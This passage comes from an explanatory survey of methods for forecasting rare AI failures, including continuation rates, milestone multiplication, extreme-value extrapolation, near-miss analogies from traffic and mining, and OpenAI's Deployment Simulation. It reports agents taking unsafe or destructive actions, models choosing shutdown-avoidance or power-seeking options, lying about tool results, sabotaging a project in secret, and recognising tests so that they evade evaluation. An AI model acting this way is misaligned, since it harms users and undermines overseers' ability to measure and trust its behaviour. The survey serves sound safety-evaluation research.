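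Anthropic found this effect in its own data. Opus 4.6, for example, was more destructive when it continued from its own records than from other models' records. For the June comparison, Anthropic therefore took records from several models, tested every model on each set, and averaged the results. This should make the comparison fairer, but the averaged rates still aren't ordinary probabilities of harm, because every record comes from a session that went wrong.

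In *AURA-EVAL*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut existing records of agents at work both where the risk first appears and just before the risky action. They then edited the records to change one aspect of the risk at a time, such as how many people the action affects. They judged the next action of 20 models on the resulting 1,249 test items. When there was a safe way to do what the user asked, the leading closed models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases. When there was no safe way, they acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases, and general open models in 58% to 83%. Removing a review step that would have caught the action turned 52% of previously safe responses into unsafe ones.

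These are also rates at which an agent goes on to cause harm from a given state, so they don't measure how often it would meet a request with no safe way to fulfill it. The results show that the probability of harm can differ greatly between nearly identical histories, so a continuation rate from one set of records may not apply to another.

### Multiplying the rates of separate steps

A tester who can't observe a whole run succeeding might measure every step and multiply the results. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods of this kind to estimate whether agents could complete dangerous tasks. In the milestone method, testers divide the task into steps that the agent must complete in order. They start the agent at each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, then multiply the success rates. They can start each step from the agent's own successful attempts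 at the earlier ones, which makes the method close to splitting, or from a solution written by a person.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete, so they could compare its estimates with the results of 100 full runs per task. They took 100 samples at each milestone. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the measured success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for just one task. When any run with the right final answer counted, the measured rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

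The agents had found routes that skipped or reordered the milestones, but real users and victims care about the outcome, not the route. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks in which each step depended on the one before, so the error is likely to be worse for open-ended tasks, such as fixing the bugs in a large program, which a programmer can do in many different orders.

For the single exception under the stricter count, the estimate depended heavily on the starting point. The agent completed this task in one of 100 full runs. When the researchers started the second step from the agent's own solutions to the first, the estimated completion rate was 0.1%. When they started it from a solution written by a person, the estimate was 4.3%. Only seven of the agent's 100 attempts had passed the first step, all with poor work that made the next step harder. Because the full runs produced only one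 success, the true rate could be near either estimate.

Phuong and colleagues' other method, expert best-of-N, is for steps the agent never completes alone. Testers sample N possible next messages and sort them from most to least probable. A human expert picks the first one that would make progress, and the agent continues from there. If the expert picks the message in position i, that message contributes a factor of

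1/(i(i + 1))

to the estimated probability of completing the task. The factor is 1/2 for the first message, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Over all positions, the factors add up to 1, like probabilities.

The factor depends on the position of the message, not on how likely the agent was to make progress. If nearly every message would work, the factor should be close to 1, but it can never exceed 1/2. If an agent always completes a task that takes 20 easy messages, its estimated probability of success would still be about one in a million. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the estimates were too low for every task and had little relation to the true rates. The expert's choices can still uncover a rare ability, which testers could then measure in another way.

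Multiplying success rates can also fail when the milestones are right and the starting states are realistic, because a hidden cause may affect several steps at once. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones. Suppose something makes the agent succeed at everything it tries in 1% of deployments, and in the rest it always fails. If testers start each trial afresh, they measure a success rate of 1% at each milestone, and the product is 1 in 10,000, but the true probability of passing both is 1 in 100. A measured rate is safe to use only if it is an upper limit on the agent's chance of success after every possible history, not just on average.

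A similar hidden cause could mislead testers about sabotage. Suppose a phrase that appears in 1 of every 1,000 tasks makes a model both start and continue sabotage, and the model does neither without it. A test of fresh tasks would measure a starting rate of 1 in 1,000, and a continuation test that inserts sabotage into ordinary tasks would measure the same rate of continuing. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, but the true rate of starting and continuing is 1 in 1,000. Restarting the model from sabotage that it began itself would avoid the mistake, because the phrase would still be in the history and the model would continue every time.

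## From the risk of single queries to risk at deployment scale

A developer who has tested a chatbot on 1,000 dangerous requests may want to know what will happen over the next 100,000. If the model refused every request, a count of failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring how likely each request was to get a harmful answer, even though it didn't get one.

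Suppose two models each refuse all 1,000 requests. For the first model, no request had more than a one-in-a-billion chance of a harmful answer. For the second, ten requests had a chance of at least 1 in 1,000, and one of those had a chance of 1 in 100. The models have the same record, but the second will probably give a harmful answer much sooner as requests accumulate.

Jones and colleagues call the probability that a fixed query produces the target behavior the query's elicitation probability. It is the harm probability h after the query is complete and before the response begins. The average elicitation probability over all queries is the failure rate, p.

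### Three measures of deployment risk

Suppose users will send n queries after release. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. It matters most when an attacker can find the best query and reuse it.
- The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold, such as 0.5. Such queries cause harm routinely and not just through an unlucky sample.
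- The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful response if the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i.

The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 63%.

### Extending a line through the riskiest queries

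A small test set probably won't contain the riskiest queries of a large deployment, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries it does contain:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of the m test queries.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Treat the i-th highest as the score that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all queries exceed.
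4. Fit a straight line, log(fraction of queries above ψ) = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is −(log n + b)/a, which the tester converts back to a probability.

A straight line on this scale means that −log p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.001, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 0.01. Then −log p falls by a third from the first threshold to the second. If the line holds, it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

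| Fraction of queries above this level | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |

Simply multiplying the probability by ten at each step would have given 0.1 and then 1.

The forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries is therefore 0.13. The line reaches a probability of 0.1 at about one query in 51,000, which is the behavior frequency for that threshold. The aggregate risk is far higher than the worst-query risk. If the line is right, the riskiest 1% of queries alone would produce about five harmful responses on average per 100,000 queries overall, so the chance of at least one is over 99%. A test with one response to each of 1,000 queries would catch a harmful response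 from this group only about 5% of the time.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the highest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest value approaches one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the fraction of values above a high score falls in a roughly straight line as that score increases. Jones and colleagues expect this shape by analogy with training. When developers train a model with more computing power, the logarithm of its prediction error tends to fall steadily, and searching through more queries is also a kind of optimization. They offer this only as intuition, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its predictions are.

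### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments concerned instructions for 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and used them to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants.

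In most of these tests, the target behavior was one fixed sentence containing a correct piece of the instructions. A tester can calculate the probability of such a sentence by feeding it to the model once, with no sampling. The researchers measured behavior frequency as the probability of a single keyword in that sentence, given the words before it.

They compared the line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

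| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous substances: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line's forecasts of worst-query risk for the dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

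Some of the line's forecasts were off by a very large factor. Even if every forecast in the successful 72% had been off by a full factor of ten, the rest would have to be off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average to produce the overall error of 1.7 orders of magnitude. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

The rows on misaligned choices come from an experiment without attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each system prompt, the model answered two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the model's probability of choosing the misaligned option.

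The errors were larger on questions for which no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option more likely than not, which is where a forecast matters most. On these questions, the line's average error in worst-query risk was 0.19, a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. The two methods were about equally accurate when the researchers scored sets of ten questions together. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does in open-ended situations.

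### When testers have to sample the responses

A model can give dangerous instructions in many different words, so the probability of any one wording can be far below the probability of a harmful response. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 queries and 100 or 500 sampled responses to each. They counted a response as harmful if the keyword appeared anywhere in it.

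The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17, again a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest value in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in the test and above 0.5 in deployment, the line predicted the change 75% of the time.

But the researchers compared the forecasts with the highest measured probability, which tends to be above the highest true probability, as with the measured peak of a run. A forecast based on equally noisy measurements could predict the measured value correctly and still overstate the real risk.

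Sampling also removes much of the method's advantage. Taking 100 responses to each of 1,000 queries requires 100,000 responses. A tester could instead take one response to each of 100,000 different queries and observe directly how often harm occurs at that scale. Extrapolation saves work if new queries are scarce or if the tester can find each probability with little compute, for example with the importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used for their forecasts. Jones and colleagues also suggest that testers stop sampling early from queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

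The keyword is also an imperfect substitute for harm, since a harmless response might contain it and a harmful one might not. Measures based only on the start of a response have a similar weakness. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) studied a model instructed to keep a password secret. In 170 of the 388 sampled responses that leaked it, the password appeared only after the first token, so a first-token measure would have missed 44% of the leaks.

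### When the line misses the worst queries

With only ten points, the highest ones strongly affect the slope. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top-0.1% value depends on a single query. If that value had been 0.005 instead of 0.01 in the earlier example, the forecast for one query in 100,000 would have been 0.044 instead of 0.13. If it had been 0.02, the forecast would have been 0.29.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that this noise tends to make the forecasts too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the level that one query in 1,001 exceeds. But when averaged on a logarithmic scale, the chance of exceeding that score is lower than one in 1,001, so the line usually climbs too fast. This fits Jones and colleagues' results, in which overestimates were more common than underestimates.

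A rare kind of query causes the opposite error. Suppose 1 in 5,000 queries uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about 20. A line fitted to the other queries would not reflect the trick, and a good fit to the test data doesn't rule out such queries. Importance sampling has a similar problem with missed routes.

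Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates on real prompts too. They took messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that each of eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families would begin its response with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, every model's highest probability exceeded the forecast at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size with the largest underestimate for each model, the highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend from small models to large ones.

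A larger test set changed the direction of the error but didn't remove it. For the smallest Qwen3 model, forecasts of the same kind of score for ten times as many prompts were on average too low when made from 1,000 test prompts and too high when made from 5,000 or 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that the probabilities level off near a ceiling while the line keeps rising, but their checks did not confirm this.

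Testers could estimate the shape of the tail instead of assuming it. The generalized Pareto distribution has an extra parameter for this shape, which is zero for the exponential tail that the straight line implies. But *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that such estimates can produce false positives.

All these forecasts also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This may not hold, because attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount in their highest scores once the deployment is large enough. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked forecasts against real production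 traffic.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model to make its risk easier to forecast. In the password task, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But without a safeguard, the training could improve the forecast by making the model more dangerous. In one such run, the forecast became more accurate, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

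### Repeated attempts at the same query

Aggregate risk assumes that the model answers each query once, but an attacker can try again. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) extrapolates from a few attempts per query to many. It assumes that the chance of success per attempt varies between queries according to a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes.

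When success rates vary across queries, extrapolating from the average alone can greatly overstate how many queries an attacker can eventually break. If every query has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts per query succeed on 63% of queries. If the average is still 1% but most queries almost never succeed and a few succeed easily, as in a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, 100 attempts per query succeed on only 22%.

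### Rare inputs to a deterministic model

If a model is deterministic and no test query fails, the elicitation probabilities are all 0, so there is no line to fit. Wu and Hilton study this case under the name low probability estimation. They estimate the probability that a random input makes a chosen token the model's most likely output. The same probability is the target in the later tests of GA-AMLS.

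The experiments used three small models and eight ways of generating random inputs, such as strings of Spanish tokens or capital letters after "She screamed:". Reference probabilities came from about 4.3 billion samples per setting, and the target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for direct sampling to be useful.

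Two of the methods, ITGIS and MHIS, use importance sampling over inputs. ITGIS samples an input token more often the more it tends to raise the target token's score. MHIS changes one token at a time in a long random walk, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

The other two methods don't need to find an input that produces the target. QLD, which the GA-AMLS tests also included, pairs parts of different activations as if they were independent. 65,000 samples give about 4 billion pairs, enough to detect a one-in-a-billion event if the parts are in fact independent. GLD, a simple baseline, records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score on each input. It then fits a bell curve to these gaps to estimate how often the gap would reach zero.

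Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. GLD was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token, even though it measures how close each input came to the target. Like the log-normal baseline in Jones and colleagues' study, GLD relies mostly on typical inputs, which predicted the extremes poorly in both studies.

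This ranking depends partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their error measure is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that testers would not have those probabilities in real use.

Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't search for failures. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it practically impossible to find an input that gives a particular output. But the probability of getting that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

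A similar problem could arise with a deceptive model that behaves well until it sees signs of real deployment. Wu and Hilton suggest generating inputs so varied that every possible deployment input has at least a tiny probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model's behavior on random inputs could not meet it by accident. Their experiments are far from this, since they cover single tokens and inputs whose tokens are independent.

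### Evidence from newer models

Later work has extended these methods to larger models, but mostly for other kinds of failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling over inputs to measure how often models make mistakes on tasks they almost always get right. For models with error rates of about 0.1% to 0.01%, its estimates had a relative error of about 1%. Among models with over 99.9% accuracy, failure rates still differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

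Eshra and colleagues tested leading models from 2026, but for overlong responses instead of harm. Schwarzer and Niekum studied models from 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters. They did not repeat the experiment on dangerous substances, because that would have required releasing potentially dangerous material.

None of these studies repeats Jones and colleagues' forecasts on a leading 2026 model. Outside researchers would often have to estimate the probabilities by sampling, because many companies don't let users see the probability of every token. Models that reason before answering are also harder to measure, because the probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning that could come before it. A tester can't calculate that average by feeding the model a fixed sentence once.

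## Whether near misses predict deployment failures better than failure counts

A developer who has seen no failures from either of two agents might restart both from saved points, count the near misses, and release the agent with fewer. The argument for relying on near misses has four premises:

1. Near misses are common enough to count.
2. Near misses and failures have the same causes.
3. The relation between near misses and failures is the same in deployment as in testing.
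4. The errors in measuring near misses are smaller than the gain from having more events to count.

A developer needs all four premises to get a better forecast for changed conditions, but only those about frequency and measurement error to get a less noisy estimate of the failure rate under test conditions. If testers measure the harm probability at a fixed step in every run, its average equals that failure rate whatever the causes are.

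The agent with fewer near misses can be much more dangerous when conditions change. Suppose two agents each delete live data in 1 of 10,000 runs. Agent A connects to the live database in 1% of runs and then has a 1% chance of deleting data. Agent B connects in only 0.02% of runs but then has a 50% chance. In 10,000 runs, A has about 99 near misses at level 0.01 and B has about one. If customers then give the agents work that requires a live connection in 10% of runs, A will delete data in 1 of 1,000 runs and B in 1 of 20. The developer could have predicted this by recording how often each agent connected and how likely it was to delete data once connected, but not from the number of failures or near misses alone.

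### How many more events near misses provide

At level 0.1, there can be at most nine near misses for every failure. The ratio of near-crashes to crashes on the road is similar. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) compared 69 crashes with 761 near-crashes from a naturalistic driving study, which recorded everyday driving in about 100 ordinary cars fitted with cameras and sensors. A near-crash was an event in which someone had to brake or swerve close to the limits of the vehicle to avoid a crash. Crashes made up 8% of the combined total, so a near-crash is roughly comparable to a near miss at level 0.08.

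Counting ten times as many events reduces the count's relative error by a factor of about three. If an agent fails on average once in 10,000 runs, a test of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of producing no failures. If near misses at level 0.1 are as common as possible, the same test has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing neither a failure nor a near miss.

Finding one near miss, however, takes about as many continuations as finding one failure takes full runs. Near misses therefore save compute only to the extent that continuations are shorter than full runs, or that testers can choose where to restart without using much compute.

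### Whether near misses and failures share causes

A near miss found by restarting an agent from the same state is linked to failure by definition, because some of the restarted runs end in harm. Looser measures, such as counts of skipped checks, have no such link, and road safety researchers have argued for decades about whether their own looser measures predict crashes.

Guo and colleagues set two conditions for using near-crashes as a substitute for crashes: the two should have similar causes and be common in the same circumstances. Direct evidence on causes was hard to get, so they compared the circumstances. Crash frequency was 1.23 times as high for each additional near-crash a driver had. Crashes and near-crashes also rose and fell together across weather and lighting conditions, but the ratio between them changed with traffic density, road alignment and road surface condition.

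If the ratio of near-crashes to crashes changes with conditions, counting the two together biases estimates of risk. Suppose dry roads have 11 near-crashes per crash, and ice quadruples crashes but only doubles near-crashes. The combined count is then (4 + 22)/12, or about 2.2 times as high on ice. Collecting more data would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 4. In Guo and colleagues' data, adding near-crashes narrowed the confidence intervals but always made risk factors look less dangerous than crashes alone did. They recommend using near-crashes in small studies with few crashes, and treat the resulting estimates as lower bounds.

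Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, argues that near-crashes are too different from crashes to predict them. In the same data, single-vehicle events made up 54% of crashes but only 7.8% of near-crashes. The frequencies of 54 triggering factors, such as an object in the road, correlated at only 0.18 between crashes and near-crashes. With 69 crashes spread over 54 factors, chance alone would lower that correlation, but it can't easily explain the gap in single-vehicle events.

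Knipling's best example is sleeping truck drivers. In one study, a sleeping driver was the main cause of about 0.1% of recorded events (1 in 915), compared with 3.8% of serious truck crashes. Hard braking and swerving triggered the recording equipment, and a sleeping driver does neither. Another study recorded the fewest events just before dawn, when crashes caused by fatigue are most common. A company that used these events to choose work schedules could choose the most dangerous one.

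In Guo and colleagues' own figures, 6% of the events were crashes when the driver reacted, compared with 38% when the driver didn't. They regard the reaction as the last step in an event rather than a risk factor. Knipling replies that missing or faulty reactions are among the main causes of crashes.

Testers could make the same mistake with AI agents if they searched records for signs of hesitation, such as a canceled command, because an agent that never notices the danger wouldn't hesitate. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents took 97% of their unsafe actions without acknowledging any risk. Restarting an agent at regular points avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing the danger.

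### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known claim that small incidents predict large ones comes from Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents in the 1930s. He concluded from about 50,000 incidents that there are 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle, and many infer that removing the causes of small incidents will also prevent deaths. Critics reply that fatal accidents often happen without smaller incidents beforehand. Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's original data are no longer available.

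Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested whether less severe incidents predict deaths, using data from more than 25,000 US mines. Mines with more of these incidents were more likely to have a death the following year. The effects formed a triangle, with more severe incidents predicting deaths more strongly, under only some ways of sorting injuries by severity.

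A later study, *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), covered 24,910 mines and 413 fatal events. After the researchers adjusted for hours worked, each additional near miss, such as a roof fall that hurt nobody, was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal event the next year, which implies about 34% higher odds for ten more near misses. Permanently disabling injuries, though closer to death in severity, did not significantly predict fatal events. The models didn't include earlier deaths as a predictor, so they can't show whether near misses predict deaths better than past deaths do.

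Mines also reported 1.67 times as many near misses in the year after a fatal event. The mines may have become more dangerous, or people may have started reporting incidents they would previously have ignored. An AI developer that looks harder for near misses after an incident would have the same difficulty interpreting an increase.

### Extrapolating from close calls to crashes

Some road researchers extrapolate from the closest calls instead of counting them. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, studied right-angle collisions at 12 intersections with traffic lights. They filmed each intersection for eight hours and measured the time gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there from the side, where a gap of zero means a collision. They fitted an extreme value distribution to the shortest gaps and used it to estimate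 how often the gap would reach zero, without using crash records. Jones and colleagues' forecasts for language models also extend a line through the most extreme observations.

At 7 of the 12 intersections, the estimated number of crashes fell within the confidence interval from historical crash records. The estimates were very uncertain because eight hours is a short observation period. In a simulation, three to six weeks of filming gave intervals about as narrow as those from four years of crash counts. That would greatly shorten data collection, but it depends on the fitted distribution staying accurate all the way to a gap of zero.

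Later work supports the approach, with reservations. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) cites evidence that extreme value methods predict crash frequency more accurately than regression does. *Conflict-Based Models for Real-Time Crash Risk Assessment* (Jackai, Feudjio and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 studies and finds that results are sensitive to where researchers set the threshold for an extreme event, and that few researchers test their models at new sites. An earlier review of 386 studies, *A Systematic Review of Traffic Conflict-Based Safety Measures* (2021), lists the scarcity of validation studies as a critical gap. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) rates 2,000 near-crashes by severity and finds them useful for studying moderate and severe events, but calls for more work on the most extreme crashes.

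AI agents have no equivalent of the distance between two cars, which shrinks continuously to zero when they collide. However, testers can restart an agent and rerun the same situation, which is impossible with real traffic at an intersection.

### Whether test results carry over to deployment

The best evidence on whether tests predict deployment comes from Deployment Simulation, a method that Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI. They take real conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have a new model write the next response. A judge model labels the responses, and the share with a given kind of misbehavior is the forecast of its rate in deployment. After release, the researchers apply the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

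They tested the method on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations and up to 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about tool results. For GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts after its release but before looking at the outcomes. The other two analyses were retrospective.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 13 cases in which the rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Nine of these came from the retrospective analyses. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, was right in 7. The forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5.

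However, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the forecasts were closer in 8 of those. The largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

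To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real system rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests failure rates in tests can predict those in deployment well if the tests start from realistic states and the environment behaves as it does in deployment.

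Deployment Simulation counts failures among regenerated responses. It doesn't measure near misses, so it can't show whether they relate to failures the same way after release as before. Testing this would require sampling many responses in each conversation.

Because the method counts failures, it also can't measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including one.

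Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations from 2023 and 2024, so it includes little agent work.

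For coding agents, a simulation also has to supply tool results. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents and had another model simulate the tools. A judge then tried to tell the real run from the simulated one. When the simulating model could see the original run, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool results, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the judge made that mistake only 11.6% of the time.

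### Models that recognize a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment. Williams and colleagues measured signs of this in GPT-5.2. The table compares real conversations, simulated conversations, and two groups of conventional tests, one for scheming and one for reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored).

| Sign of recognition | Real conversations | Deployment Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
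|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classified the run as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model's reasoning discussed how others might oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The top row shows that the model can tell tests from real use when asked, but it may not have been thinking about this during the task. Even so, conventional tests are easy to recognize, and simulated deployments look much like real ones.

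Measuring near misses doesn't solve the problem of models recognizing tests, because a restarted run still contains the clues that revealed the test. If a model never does harm once it recognizes a test, its probability of doing harm is zero at every later state in that test. Measuring near misses would then be as misleading as counting failures, and would take more compute. Restarting from states that deployed agents reached removes many of these clues.

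Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave well. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a fictional AI project in 11 of 20 runs. It sabotaged the project in 7 of the 12 runs where it said it suspected a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. The sample is too small to show whether suspicion made sabotage more or less likely.

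### When extra events outweigh measurement error

To estimate a failure rate from a count of near misses and failures, a tester has to multiply the count by the share of these events that end in harm. An error in this share doesn't shrink as the count grows. If the tester expects M events and the share is off by a fraction b, the relative error of the estimate is about √(1/M + b²). The table compares this error with that of an ordinary count of failures, assuming that near misses and failures together are ten times as common as failures alone.

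| Failures expected in the test | Error of the failure count | Error using near misses, if the share is correct | Error using near misses, if the share is 30% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 32% | 44% |
| 4 | 50% | 16% | 34% |
| 10 | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| 100 | 10% | 3% | 30% |

If the estimated share is off by 30%, near misses are more accurate than failure counts until the test is large enough to produce about ten failures. If the estimated share is twice the true one, near misses help only when the tester expects less than one failure. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' advice to use near-crashes in small studies.

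The table leaves out the effort of finding near misses, which makes them look more useful than they are. It also doesn't account for the judge's mistakes, and the judge may label safe states as near misses. Testers can keep the error in the share small by restarting the agent they are testing instead of using a figure from an older model. But they can only measure the share in the test environment, and a new tool or a missing safeguard could change it in deployment.

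### No direct comparison so far

No published study appears to have tested whether near misses predict an AI system's failures in deployment better than failure counts do. Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with those from another extrapolation method, and AISI's continuation rates can't provide a test because none of the tested models started the sabotage on its own.

The errors of OpenAI's usual test show where a measure of closeness might help. The test was wrong in 6 of the 13 large changes, and 3 of the 6 concerned extremism. Every model had passed every extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change. In real conversations, the rate of extremist content rose by a factor of 18, fell by a factor of 2.5, then rose by a factor of almost 6. The models may still have differed in how likely they were to fail those prompts, but the researchers didn't measure this. Deployment Simulation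 predicted the direction correctly all three times, though its forecasts were near one case per 100,000 responses and so relied on very few harmful responses.

The closest work on agents tries to predict during a run whether the agent will fail. A predictor can score well just by recognizing the kind of task, and SafetyDrift may have this weakness. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines the problem, using repeated runs by the same agent to separate a task's difficulty from how a particular run is going. A comparison of near misses and failures needs the same precaution. If both are common in database tasks and rare elsewhere, they will be correlated across all tasks, even if agents with more near misses in database tasks are no more likely to fail at them.

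### Abrupt failures

Near misses don't predict failures that depend on one unlikely token, and their count can fall even as an agent becomes more dangerous. Suppose an agent has one gradual failure and one abrupt, single-token failure per 10,000 runs, and only the gradual kind produces near misses. An update halves the gradual failures and doubles the abrupt ones. Near misses fall by half, while total failures rise by 25%, from 2 to 2.5 per 10,000 runs. The average harm probability at a fixed early step would also rise by 25%, but measuring such a small probability requires sampling many continuations.

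It isn't clear how often agents fail abruptly. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* analyzed 2,518 runs. A run counted as a failure if the agent didn't complete the task, even if it did no harm. In 23% of the runs, the agent failed without making any single decisive mistake. Such failures may build up gradually, which would give testers more chances to detect them. In another 14%, the agent made an identifiable mistake but still completed the task. These runs could include near misses, but testers would have to restart the agent after the mistake to find out how likely it was to fail.

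### Training against the measure

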